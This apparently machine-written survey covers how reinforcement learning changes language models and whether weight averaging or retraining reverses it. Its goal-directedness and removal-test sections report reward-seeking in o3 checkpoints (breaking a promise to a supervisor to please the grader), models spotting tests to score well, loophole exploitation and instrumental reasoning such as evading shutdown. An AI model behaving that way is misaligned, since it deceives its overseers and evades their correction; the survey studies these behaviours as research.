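# Reversing the effects of reinforcement learning on language models by weight averaging or retraining

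## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model, and two ways of reversing it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust in stages of training. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning (RL), which has greatly improved models' ability in mathematics and programming. RL also seems to make models overconfident and reduce the number of distinct answers they give to the same question, and it may strengthen their tendency to push toward whatever earned reward in training. Researchers have tried to undo these side effects by averaging the trained weights with those of an earlier version of the model, or by training the model further on chosen text.

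### The training stages

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever way seems likely, so it may well follow a question with another question. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical recipe in which the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses so that the model learns to follow instructions.

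In RL the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, training maximises

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where θ stands for the parameters, x for a prompt, y for a response that the model samples, and r for the reward. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, supplies r. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) in its place, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and skips the reward model. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule supplies r: 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the program passes its tests, 0 if not.

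The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because their developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report how much data was used for the 7-billion-parameter version. Pretraining took 6 trillion tokens. The "Think" line was then trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models and about 200,000 preference pairs, and with RL on about 105,000 prompts. A separate line, RL-Zero, applied RL directly to the base model. Elsewhere, RL has become a larger part of training. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the new major training stage of 2025. In a longer extract on Willison's weblog, he adds that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining.

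### Why outcome rewards encourage overconfidence

When training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2, so training favours guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, attribute the overconfidence of RL-trained models to this incentive.

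The usual yardstick for overconfidence is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into groups B_m by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and weights the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 48 of them are right. All the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.48 − 0.90| = 0.42.

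ECE can improve without the model's confidence becoming more sensible. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on HotpotQA, a set of trivia-like questions. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets. The difference arose because accuracy increased from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA and hardly changed elsewhere. If the model was overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average stated confidence would have risen from about 0.93 to about 1.00 in both settings. After training, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

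In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the probability Qwen3-8B assigns to its own responses rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during RLVR. Overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports a far larger loss of calibration between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so RLVR is not the only cause.

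### Why answers become less varied

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that outcome reward narrows a model's output, but the proof shows only that the reward allows narrowing. Expected accuracy is a linear function of the probabilities the model gives to possible responses, so it reaches its maximum when one correct response has probability 1. If a problem has two correct solutions, however, a model that splits its probability evenly between them also has an expected accuracy of 1.

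The collapse results from how training updates the model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case with several equally good choices and one bad one, and proves that standard RL algorithms end up on a single good choice unless a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. For example, a model might pick correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. In the simplest algorithm, the expected change to an option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is +0.15 for A and +0.10 for B. A therefore pulls ahead, and because the model then samples it more often, its lead keeps growing.

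RL training usually limits collapse with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model's probabilities. In Dang and colleagues' analysis, the penalty prevents total collapse but only keeps the good choices in the proportions they started with, so RL cannot add variety that the starting model lacked. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the reward objective itself, and treats the penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

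Researchers often measure the effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success rate ρ,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average success rate of 0.5 with a single try. With four tries per problem, the first model's rate rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, while the second's stays at 0.5 because it repeats the same answers.

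Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when comparing base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 tries. Lucky guesses could have produced this lead, so the researchers also checked the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved in a set of school problems. For 24 of the base model's 25, at least one solution was soundly reasoned. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

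That may be a limit of those runs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, the standard procedure has no successful attempt to reinforce. On this account, training on problems in a better order can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

People also blame RL for losses of diversity in a model's answers that happened earlier in training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from each Olmo 3 checkpoint and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

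| Olmo 3 line | Supervised stage | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity in the Think line came from imitating two teacher models. RL also reduced diversity in some cases. In the Instruct line, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on one set of school mathematics problems. Not all the lost diversity was useful, since some of it consisted of different wrong answers. Anyone hoping to restore diversity by averaging still has to choose the earlier checkpoint carefully, because one from just before RL may already have lost most of it.

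### Goal-directed behaviour and the evidence about it

A model behaves in a goal-directed way when it keeps working toward an outcome despite obstacles or changed circumstances. Researchers can test for this by choosing an outcome, then blocking the usual route to it, undoing some of the model's progress, or changing the model's beliefs about what will bring it about. If the model's actions shift so that it still reaches the outcome, the behaviour is goal-directed, whereas a habit would continue unchanged or break down.

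Failure is harder to read, because a model may fail for lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking how much of its ability a model actually uses:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average score, R_random is the average score of random actions, and R_capable is the score the model could reach by fully using its skills, which the study estimates from separate subtasks. For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest two-block tower. Random choices average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5. In another task, the tower is knocked down partway through, and the study records whether the model starts again. Most of the models tested in early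 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Reasoning models repeatedly made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult, so the study cannot establish the effects of heavy RL.

RL is likely to strengthen such behaviour because reward depends on the outcome, so training reinforces whatever led to success, and recovering from a setback succeeds more often than giving up. Less desirably, RL may also teach the model to work out what the grader rewards, since doing so increases reward in almost every training environment.

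Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for that strategy in checkpoints from the RL run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At an early checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completing the task broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

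Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that late checkpoints were not simply better at absorbing documents. In a related set of coding tests, they replaced the grader's preferences with those of users and developers. The gap between users and developers changed comparatively little over the run, while the grader's influence trended upward. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 that the public used. They do show a disposition that grew during RL and meets the definition above, since the model's means changed with its beliefs about what would earn reward.

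Smaller experiments have found similar effects. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it then also made more selfish choices in unrelated games and questionnaires. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four training games without being told to.

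The Olmo 3 checkpoints show a different pattern. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Think model on InstrumentalEval, a 76-task benchmark for instrumental reasoning. This is reasoning toward steps that would serve many different goals, such as evading shutdown or making copies of oneself. It appeared in 25.0% of responses after supervised fine-tuning, 38.2% after DPO and 46.1% at step 200 of RLVR, then fell to 11.8% by the end of RLVR. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

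The size of the fall is uncertain. On the underlying scale from 0 to 1, the average score dropped only from 0.303 to 0.224, so much of the change in percentages reflects answers crossing the 0.5 threshold. Two AI judges agreed on about 69% of verdicts overall and on only 55% at the peak. The experiment also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If late checkpoints reason for longer, the responses they produced may have been cut off before showing as much of the behaviour being judged. The benchmark scores written reasoning and does not test whether a model persists when it meets obstacles. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that more RL means more instrumental behaviour. The o3 evidence is stronger, but it concerns one run and one goal, the grader's approval.

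### Averaging the weights

Weight interpolation, also called weight averaging or merging, combines an earlier checkpoint with a later one:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ_early + λθ_late.

The mixing coefficient λ is the later model's share of the average, so λ = 0 gives the earlier model and λ = 1 gives the later one. The formula applies to each parameter separately. If a weight was 0.20 before RL and 0.30 after it, λ = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. This is the same as adding a fraction λ of the weight difference, θ_late − θ_early, to the earlier model. Averaging requires access to both sets of weights but no training.

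Averaging the weights of two models may not produce a working model. Two networks that started from different random weights can perform the same task with their internal units arranged differently, so averaging them blends unrelated parts. Models with a common ancestor usually avoid this problem because further training starts from the same arrangement and moves the weights only a little. This favourable case is called linear mode connectivity, which means that along the straight line between two sets of weights, the model's error never rises much above its level at the ends. People often picture the two models as lying in the same valley, with no ridge of high error between them.

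Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, compared the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. The two sets of weights pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Similarity alone does not establish connectivity, which depends on what happens along the path between the models. The better evidence is that accuracy rose smoothly as they increased λ. However, Hu and colleagues found that going beyond the later model, to λ above 1, ruined performance.

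RL may be a good candidate for reversal because it changes a model comparatively little. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a very simple (rank-one) part of the weight change recovers the main adjustments to a model's reasoning. The base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was about the same for reasoning written before and after RL. It was markedly higher for reasoning written after supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs).

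But interpolation shrinks the whole weight difference, so it can weaken useful skills as well as unwanted dispositions. It helps only if they weaken at different rates as λ changes, for instance if the model keeps its mathematical skill at λ = 0.6 but loses most of its overconfidence. The formula gives no reason to expect goal-directed behaviour to be among the first to weaken.

### Supervised retraining

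Supervised retraining needs no earlier checkpoint. It starts from the RL-trained model and goes on training it to imitate chosen text, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_θ is the probability the model gives to each token y_t of the text, after the prompt x and the tokens before it. Whether the text achieves anything does not enter the formula. The text might be ordinary web pages, harmless conversations, or answers with well-judged statements of confidence, and the training can change every weight or only a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to the model.

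Olmo 3's development happened to include a test of this idea. The Instruct line started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, which had already lost most of its diversity, and went through supervised training again on data from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues found that this restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This shows that training on broad data can restore some diversity, but not that it can undo the effects of RL, because the loss came from earlier supervised training.

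Retraining acts directly only on the kinds of text it includes. If the data consist of friendly conversation, any improvement in the model's conduct as a coding agent has to come from generalisation. Even on the chosen text, retraining provides no correction when a model produces the right words for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about training against reward-seeking, where a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can be indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend.

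### Four tests of removal

A treated model may behave better because the disposition has gone, or because the treatment has suppressed it where people usually look. The natural first step is to test the model in unfamiliar settings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which had to find its way across a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance, and when a locked door blocked the path it always fetched the key. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where there was no door, which suggests that part of what looked like planning was attraction to a familiar object. For a retrained model, the new settings should include ones where the old goal and the intended behaviour would lead to different actions.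 This test can fail because capable models can recognise it. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model noticed the contrast between grader and user and chose the user because it expected that answer to score well.

A disposition can also survive in situations like those where the model learned it. Højmark and colleagues note that in ordinary chat a model might rely on a sense of what satisfies users, while in tasks that look like its RL environments it might reason about graders. The second test therefore uses prompts that resemble the original training, with the same tools, formats and visible scoring. Without this test, an experimenter can miss conditional misalignment, in which bad behaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the training data that produced it.

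Speed of relearning is another kind of evidence. The experimenter repeats a little of the original training on the treated model and counts the steps until the behaviour returns, then does the same with a model that never had it. If the behaviour returned in 50 steps in the treated model but took 1,000 in the other, that would suggest that much of the disposition was still in the treated model's weights. The two models should be about equally capable, since general skill also speeds learning. This test is harder to interpret for averaged models. At λ = 0.5 the weights are already halfway to those of the RL-trained model, so some head start is likely whether or not the behaviour was removed.

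The last test uses probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes were good at distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' answers were not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, probes were nearly perfect in every model, and post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In another experiment, 2,000 labelled examples were enough to shift the answers, while the probes on the text itself hardly changed. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar result for RL in small models playing tic-tac-toe. Training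 changed which features dominated but neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts.

Behaviour can therefore change a lot while the information behind it stays the same, which makes a single probe result hard to interpret. Finding a representation of the grader's wishes in a treated model would prove little, because the model may have had one before RL and never acted on it. Copying internal states from one checkpoint into another, as Laubrock did to trace the changed judgments, is more informative because it tests whether the action changes with them.

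## Averaging the weights from before and after reinforcement learning

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer, but it often makes the model worse at things it could already do, such as translating. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the lost abilities by averaging the model's weights with those from just before RLHF. Their experiments show what averaging does to the effects of RL and how it compares with other remedies, although the researchers were not trying to change the model's dispositions.

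### Trading reward for lost abilities

Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then applied RLHF, mainly through rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. They repeated some of the experiments with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and later tested chat models built on Mistral-7B.

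As RLHF went on, reward rose while reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily declined. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Averaging restored some of the lost ability but lowered the reward. Each value of λ gives a different trade-off between the two, so a fair comparison measures how much ability each method keeps at the same level of reward.

The simplest alternative is early stopping, which uses a checkpoint from partway through training. Lin and colleagues also tried penalties on the distance between the weights and their starting values, low-rank adapters, and a distillation penalty that kept the model's outputs close to the earlier model's. Averaging offered better compromises than nearly all of these, and in the PPO experiments it also did better than a KL penalty. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) found a similar advantage in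 RLVR with a method that makes a few quick updates and then moves the weights partway back. After 200 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.4 on mathematics benchmarks with this method and 40.6 with a KL penalty.

Another remedy, replay, mixes pretraining text into RLHF to preserve the model's old abilities. Lin and colleagues could test it on OpenLLaMA because that model's pretraining data is public. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest that the sample, 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13%, was too small to cover everything the model had learned. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share for a sample the size of the RLHF data.) Supervised retraining on general text has the same problem, since any practical sample leaves out most of the pretraining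 data.

Averaging has since become a standard baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a new way to reduce the alignment tax and compares it with weight interpolation, low-rank adapters and replay.

Lin and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without lowering reward. In their formula, λ is the RLHF model's share of the average, so this would mean keeping only a fifth of the weight change. This seems inconsistent with the trade-off they found elsewhere, and 0.2 may instead be the share of the model from before RLHF.

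### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in one part at a time, leaving the other two with their RLHF weights. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both reward and the other abilities. Averaging the middle or final layers produced different trade-offs.

Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features, and the average can draw on both sets. A classifier might recognise a dog by its shape or by the texture of its coat, for example, and a classifier that uses both is less likely to fail. In their simplified mathematical model, each feature fails with probability p, each of the two models uses n features, and they have n_o features in common. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are the same than when they are unrelated, and the difference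 in accuracy gained is

F(√2 · (1−p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1−p)√n),

where F is a cumulative distribution function and so never falls as its input grows. With n = 16, p = 0.5 and no features in common, the two inputs are 2.83 and 2, so averaging has an advantage. If the models share all 16 features, both inputs are 2 and the advantage disappears. Lin and colleagues argue that a model's early layers handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, that help with both pleasing users and translating. Averaging should therefore do the most good there.

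The formula describes a one-layer classifier and applies to language models only by analogy. It also predicts little gain if the two models share most of their features, as a model fresh from RLHF and the model it came from probably do. The experiment on separate layers is better evidence than the theory.

It led Lin and colleagues to a variant called heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each part of the network its own mixing coefficient:

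θ_k = (1−λ_k)θ_k,early + λ_kθ_k,late.

The coefficients must average to a chosen λ. If λ is 0.4, the three parts might get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. To choose the coefficients, the researchers had the RLHF model write responses, kept about 2,000 with high reward, and looked for the values that made those responses most probable. With three parts, this gave better compromises than a single coefficient. With six or nine parts, reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because more coefficients made it easier to fit the reward.

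They also applied the variant to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model made by training a version of Mistral-7B with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a set of reference answers 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. Reading comprehension scores rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation scores from 36.6 to 37.2. They compared the variant only with the original Zephyr, so the test does not show how much the separate coefficients added.

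The method would need changing before anyone used it to remove a disposition. It looks for the parts of the network where the RLHF changes matter most for high-reward responses, and preserves those changes. If the reward had encouraged the unwanted disposition, the method could preserve the disposition too.

### WARP: averaging during RLHF

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made averaging part of training. They applied RLHF to Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and averaged the weights in three steps.

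The first step changes the reference for the KL penalty from a fixed starting model to a running average of the model's own weights. This average moves 1% of the way toward the current weights after each training step. Because the reference follows the model, the penalty starts out strict and gradually loosens.

The second step merges two models trained separately from the same starting point, with the prompts in a different order for each. The differences between their weights and the starting weights were nearly at right angles to each other. If both differences have length l, their ordinary average is only about 0.71l long, so averaging pulls the model back toward its starting point. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which keeps the length at l by multiplying each difference by about 0.71 rather than 0.5 when the two models have equal shares. The merged model earned more reward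 than either of the two it was made from.

The two runs had the same purpose but moved the weights in very different directions, possibly because each weight difference consists of a useful change s, common to both runs, and a much larger accidental change specific to that run. If so, ordinary averaging keeps s and shrinks the accidental change to 71% of its length, while spherical interpolation increases s by 41% and leaves the accidental change at about its original length. Both methods make the useful change a larger share of the total.

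The third step averages the weights of the merged model and the starting model, with λ as the merged model's share. As λ fell, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs had moved from the starting model's, fell proportionally more than reward did. At the same KL divergence, the averaged models earned more reward than checkpoints from the training runs. Ramé and colleagues then started another round from the model at λ = 0.3, so each round undid 70% of its weight change before training resumed.

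WARP showed some benefit in human-style comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open model. On a scale where 0.5 means one answer is slightly better and 1.5 means it is much better, a model trained with only the first step scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, and two more rounds did not improve the score. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps across six runs, while a single run of the usual length took 9,000.

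A low KL divergence is weak evidence that averaging the weights has removed a disposition. Ramé and colleagues used it to measure how much pretrained knowledge the model had forgotten, and they trained on conversation prompts. A disposition that appears only in rare situations would hardly affect the KL divergence averaged over ordinary conversations.

### When averaging gives an earlier checkpoint

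Suppose that RL moves the weights in a straight line at a constant pace. After t steps the weights are θ_t = θ_0 + tv, where v is the change per step. Averaging the starting model with the model after T steps gives

(1−λ)θ_0 + λ(θ_0 + Tv) = θ_0 + λTv = θ_λT.

For a run of 1,000 steps, λ = 0.5 gives the weights of step 500. The averaged model has the same skills and dispositions as the model at that step, so stopping early could achieve everything that averaging does. Averaging would still be convenient, because developers often release only the final weights. If the path is straight but the pace varies, the average still matches some checkpoint, though not the one at step 500. For example, if the distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps, the average matches step 250.

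Going back to an earlier point in training can separate a disposition from a skill only if the two developed at different times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found such a case in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. The misbehaviour typically appeared only after the model had done 75% to 100% of its learning of the task, and stopping training early avoided it completely in five of seven cases. However, the training in that study was supervised. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during o3's RL run, but the model's skills presumably grew over the same period.

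Actual RLVR runs come fairly close to the straight-line case. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's values during training. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit, while values for supervised training of the same base model centred on about 0.4. The pattern held in 13 set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several RL algorithms. Outputs also changed steadily, with the model becoming more and more likely to write words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a second look at a problem.

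Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. RLVR gives a whole solution one reward, so it penalizes correct steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. Over many samples these errors tend to cancel, leaving a push toward the most common patterns in successful solutions. The direction of this push hardly changes during training. To test this explanation, they added artificial noise to supervised training. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, although too much noise lowered it again.

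Using only the weights at steps 0 and 300, they also extrapolated along the line to estimate the weights at later steps. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving until about step 900, which is λ = 3 in the averaging formula. The failures that Hu and colleagues saw above λ = 1 came from combining base models with instruction-tuned ones, which are separated by much more varied training.

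Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found an even simpler pattern beneath a path that is curved overall. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems for 500 steps and saved the weights after every step. For each tensor, meaning one array of weights such as a matrix in a single layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounted for most of the movement. They could then approximate the tensor's path as

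θ_t ≈ θ_0 + c_t v₁,

where v₁ is that direction and c_t is the distance moved along it. In most tensors c_t followed a straight line with an R² above 0.98. Models rebuilt from this one direction per tensor kept nearly all the accuracy gained in training, in line with the earlier rank-one findings.

The pattern was regular enough to predict the results of training. From the first 75 steps, Wei and colleagues estimated the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at step 500. The estimated model solved 71.6% of test problems, compared with 71.5% for the fully trained model and 48.2% for the base model. Some longer predictions failed badly. The model estimated for step 1,000 of Qwen3-8B-Base's training, based on the first 50 steps, solved only 22.7%.

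Along the main direction, an average at λ = 0.5 is therefore close to a checkpoint from the middle of the run. The evidence comes from one RL algorithm, one subject and one family of models, and it concerns only accuracy. A disposition that doesn't affect accuracy on mathematics problems could lie partly in the smaller movements that Wei and colleagues discarded, and their test would not have detected it.

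### Why averaging can beat early stopping

Lin and colleagues found that averaging offered better compromises than early stopping, although the two would offer the same compromises if every training path were straight. This may be partly because they used rejection sampling, which trains a model to imitate selected responses. Each round is therefore a form of supervised training, which Wang and colleagues found follows a much less direct path than RLVR. Lin and colleagues also tested only four early-stopping checkpoints, from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, so they may have missed a better stopping point.

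The WARP experiments are a stronger test, because they used an RL algorithm that learns directly from reward and evaluated the model every 100 steps. The interpolated models still did better than the checkpoints. But the interpolated models came from merging two or more runs, and the merging may explain some of their advantage.

Noise offers a more general explanation. Suppose the weights move steadily in one direction while also drifting at random:

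θ_t = θ_0 + tv + e_t,

where the squared length of the random part e_t grows in proportion to t. At step 500 of a 1,000-step run, its expected squared length is 500σ², for some constant σ². Averaging the first and last models at λ = 0.5 halves the random part at step 1,000, which reduces its expected squared length from 1,000σ² to 250σ². The averaged model has therefore made the same progress as the step-500 checkpoint with half the squared noise.

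Wei and colleagues found some support for this idea. They credit the success of their predictions to "denoising", since keeping only the main direction discards random movement. When they predicted the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without this step, accuracy at step 500 was 70.7% instead of 71.6%. This difference is small, and denoising may help averaging even less, because prediction magnifies noise whereas averaging reduces it.

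If averaging reduces the alignment tax by reducing noise, its success there is little evidence of whether it can remove a disposition. The reward did not encourage OpenLLaMA to become worse at French, so that loss was an accident of training, and averaging may have repaired it by reducing accidental changes. Reward-seeking, however, earns reward. The updates that strengthen it are likely to point in much the same direction throughout training, as are the updates that strengthen skill, and averaging would then weaken both.

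RLVR may also leave less accidental damage to repair. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL and supervised training to checkpoints from the pretraining of a new model. RL left general abilities essentially unchanged, while supervised training made them worse. Combining the two through parallel averaging gave the best results and also preserved general abilities.

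### How well RL-trained skills survive merging

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how well different skills survive weight averaging. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, using supervised training for one set of models and RL for another, then merged pairs of models within each set. The table shows how much performance on each task dropped after ordinary averaging, compared with the model trained for that task.

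| Task | Supervised training | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −16% | −4% |
| Programming | −7% | −6% |
| Following instructions | −23% | −6% |
| Logic puzzles | −64% | −56% |
| Ranking | −2% | −2% |

The average score of the RL-trained models fell by 17% after merging. The paper reports a 22% loss for the supervised models, but their scores before merging average 65.1, not 61.5 as printed, so the loss is 26%. The gap was wider with TIES, a merging method that removes small weight changes and resolves conflicts in the direction of the rest before combining them. With TIES, the RL-trained models lost 7%, and the supervised models lost 23% after the same correction. The RL-trained models also did better with two other base models and two other RL algorithms.

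RL changed the weights much less than supervised training did. In mathematics, the weight difference had a length of 0.78 after RL and 6.50 after supervised training. Part of the reason is that in RL a model learns from its own responses, which it was already likely to produce. To check this, Ren and colleagues used supervised training on a selection of a model's own responses, and the length was 2.36. They also argue that RL updates shrink as a model gets better at its task, because when nearly every response succeeds, the rewards differ too little to teach it much. Supervised training keeps pushing the model toward the chosen text.

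Small changes make it more likely that an average of a model and its predecessor will work, although Ren and colleagues did not test that combination. Their results still give some idea of what to expect. If two models have weight differences δ₁ and δ₂ from the same base model, their average is

θ_0 + ½δ₁ + ½δ₂.

Each skill's weight change is therefore halved, as it would be at λ = 0.5, and half of another model's change is added. Performance fell by only 4% on mathematics but by 56% on logic puzzles. Some of the loss on puzzles came from interference between the models, since TIES reduced that loss to 24%.

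Averaging with the same λ can thus weaken some skills learned through RL much more than others. Ren and colleagues did not measure dispositions, so their results do not show whether goal-directed behaviour would fade as quickly as the ability to solve logic puzzles or last as well as mathematical skill. If it lasted as well as mathematical skill, λ = 0.5 would leave most of it in place, and a value low enough to remove it would probably remove much of the mathematical skill too.

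## Merging base and instruction-tuned models to restore calibration

Lin and colleagues averaged an RLHF model with the checkpoint from just before RLHF. Hu and colleagues used the base model instead, so their averages partly undo all the training after pretraining. They tested whether this would restore calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

They merged released base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Google's Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. They mainly used spherical interpolation, and checked the results with ordinary averaging and with DARE-TIES, which randomly drops part of the weight difference and scales up the rest.

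All three methods gave similar results, but the agreement between spherical and ordinary averaging means little because these two methods produce nearly the same model when the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, as Yang and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B. At λ = 0.5, the two merged versions of Qwen2.5-3B have identical scores on every test.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and offers up to ten possible answers per question; GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions; and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which tests reasoning. They measured only accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count.

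### How much calibration the models had lost

Instruction tuning had mixed effects on accuracy but worsened calibration in every pair of base and instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.53. Gemma-3-4B became slightly more accurate, but its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.64. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose less, from 0.06 to 0.19.

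Calibration worsened because the models became much more confident. On GPQA, the average confidence of the larger Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90%, but they still answered only about a third of the questions correctly. *DiCal* (2026) reports the same change in Llama-3.1-8B, which was well calibrated on a related test before post-training and overconfident afterwards.

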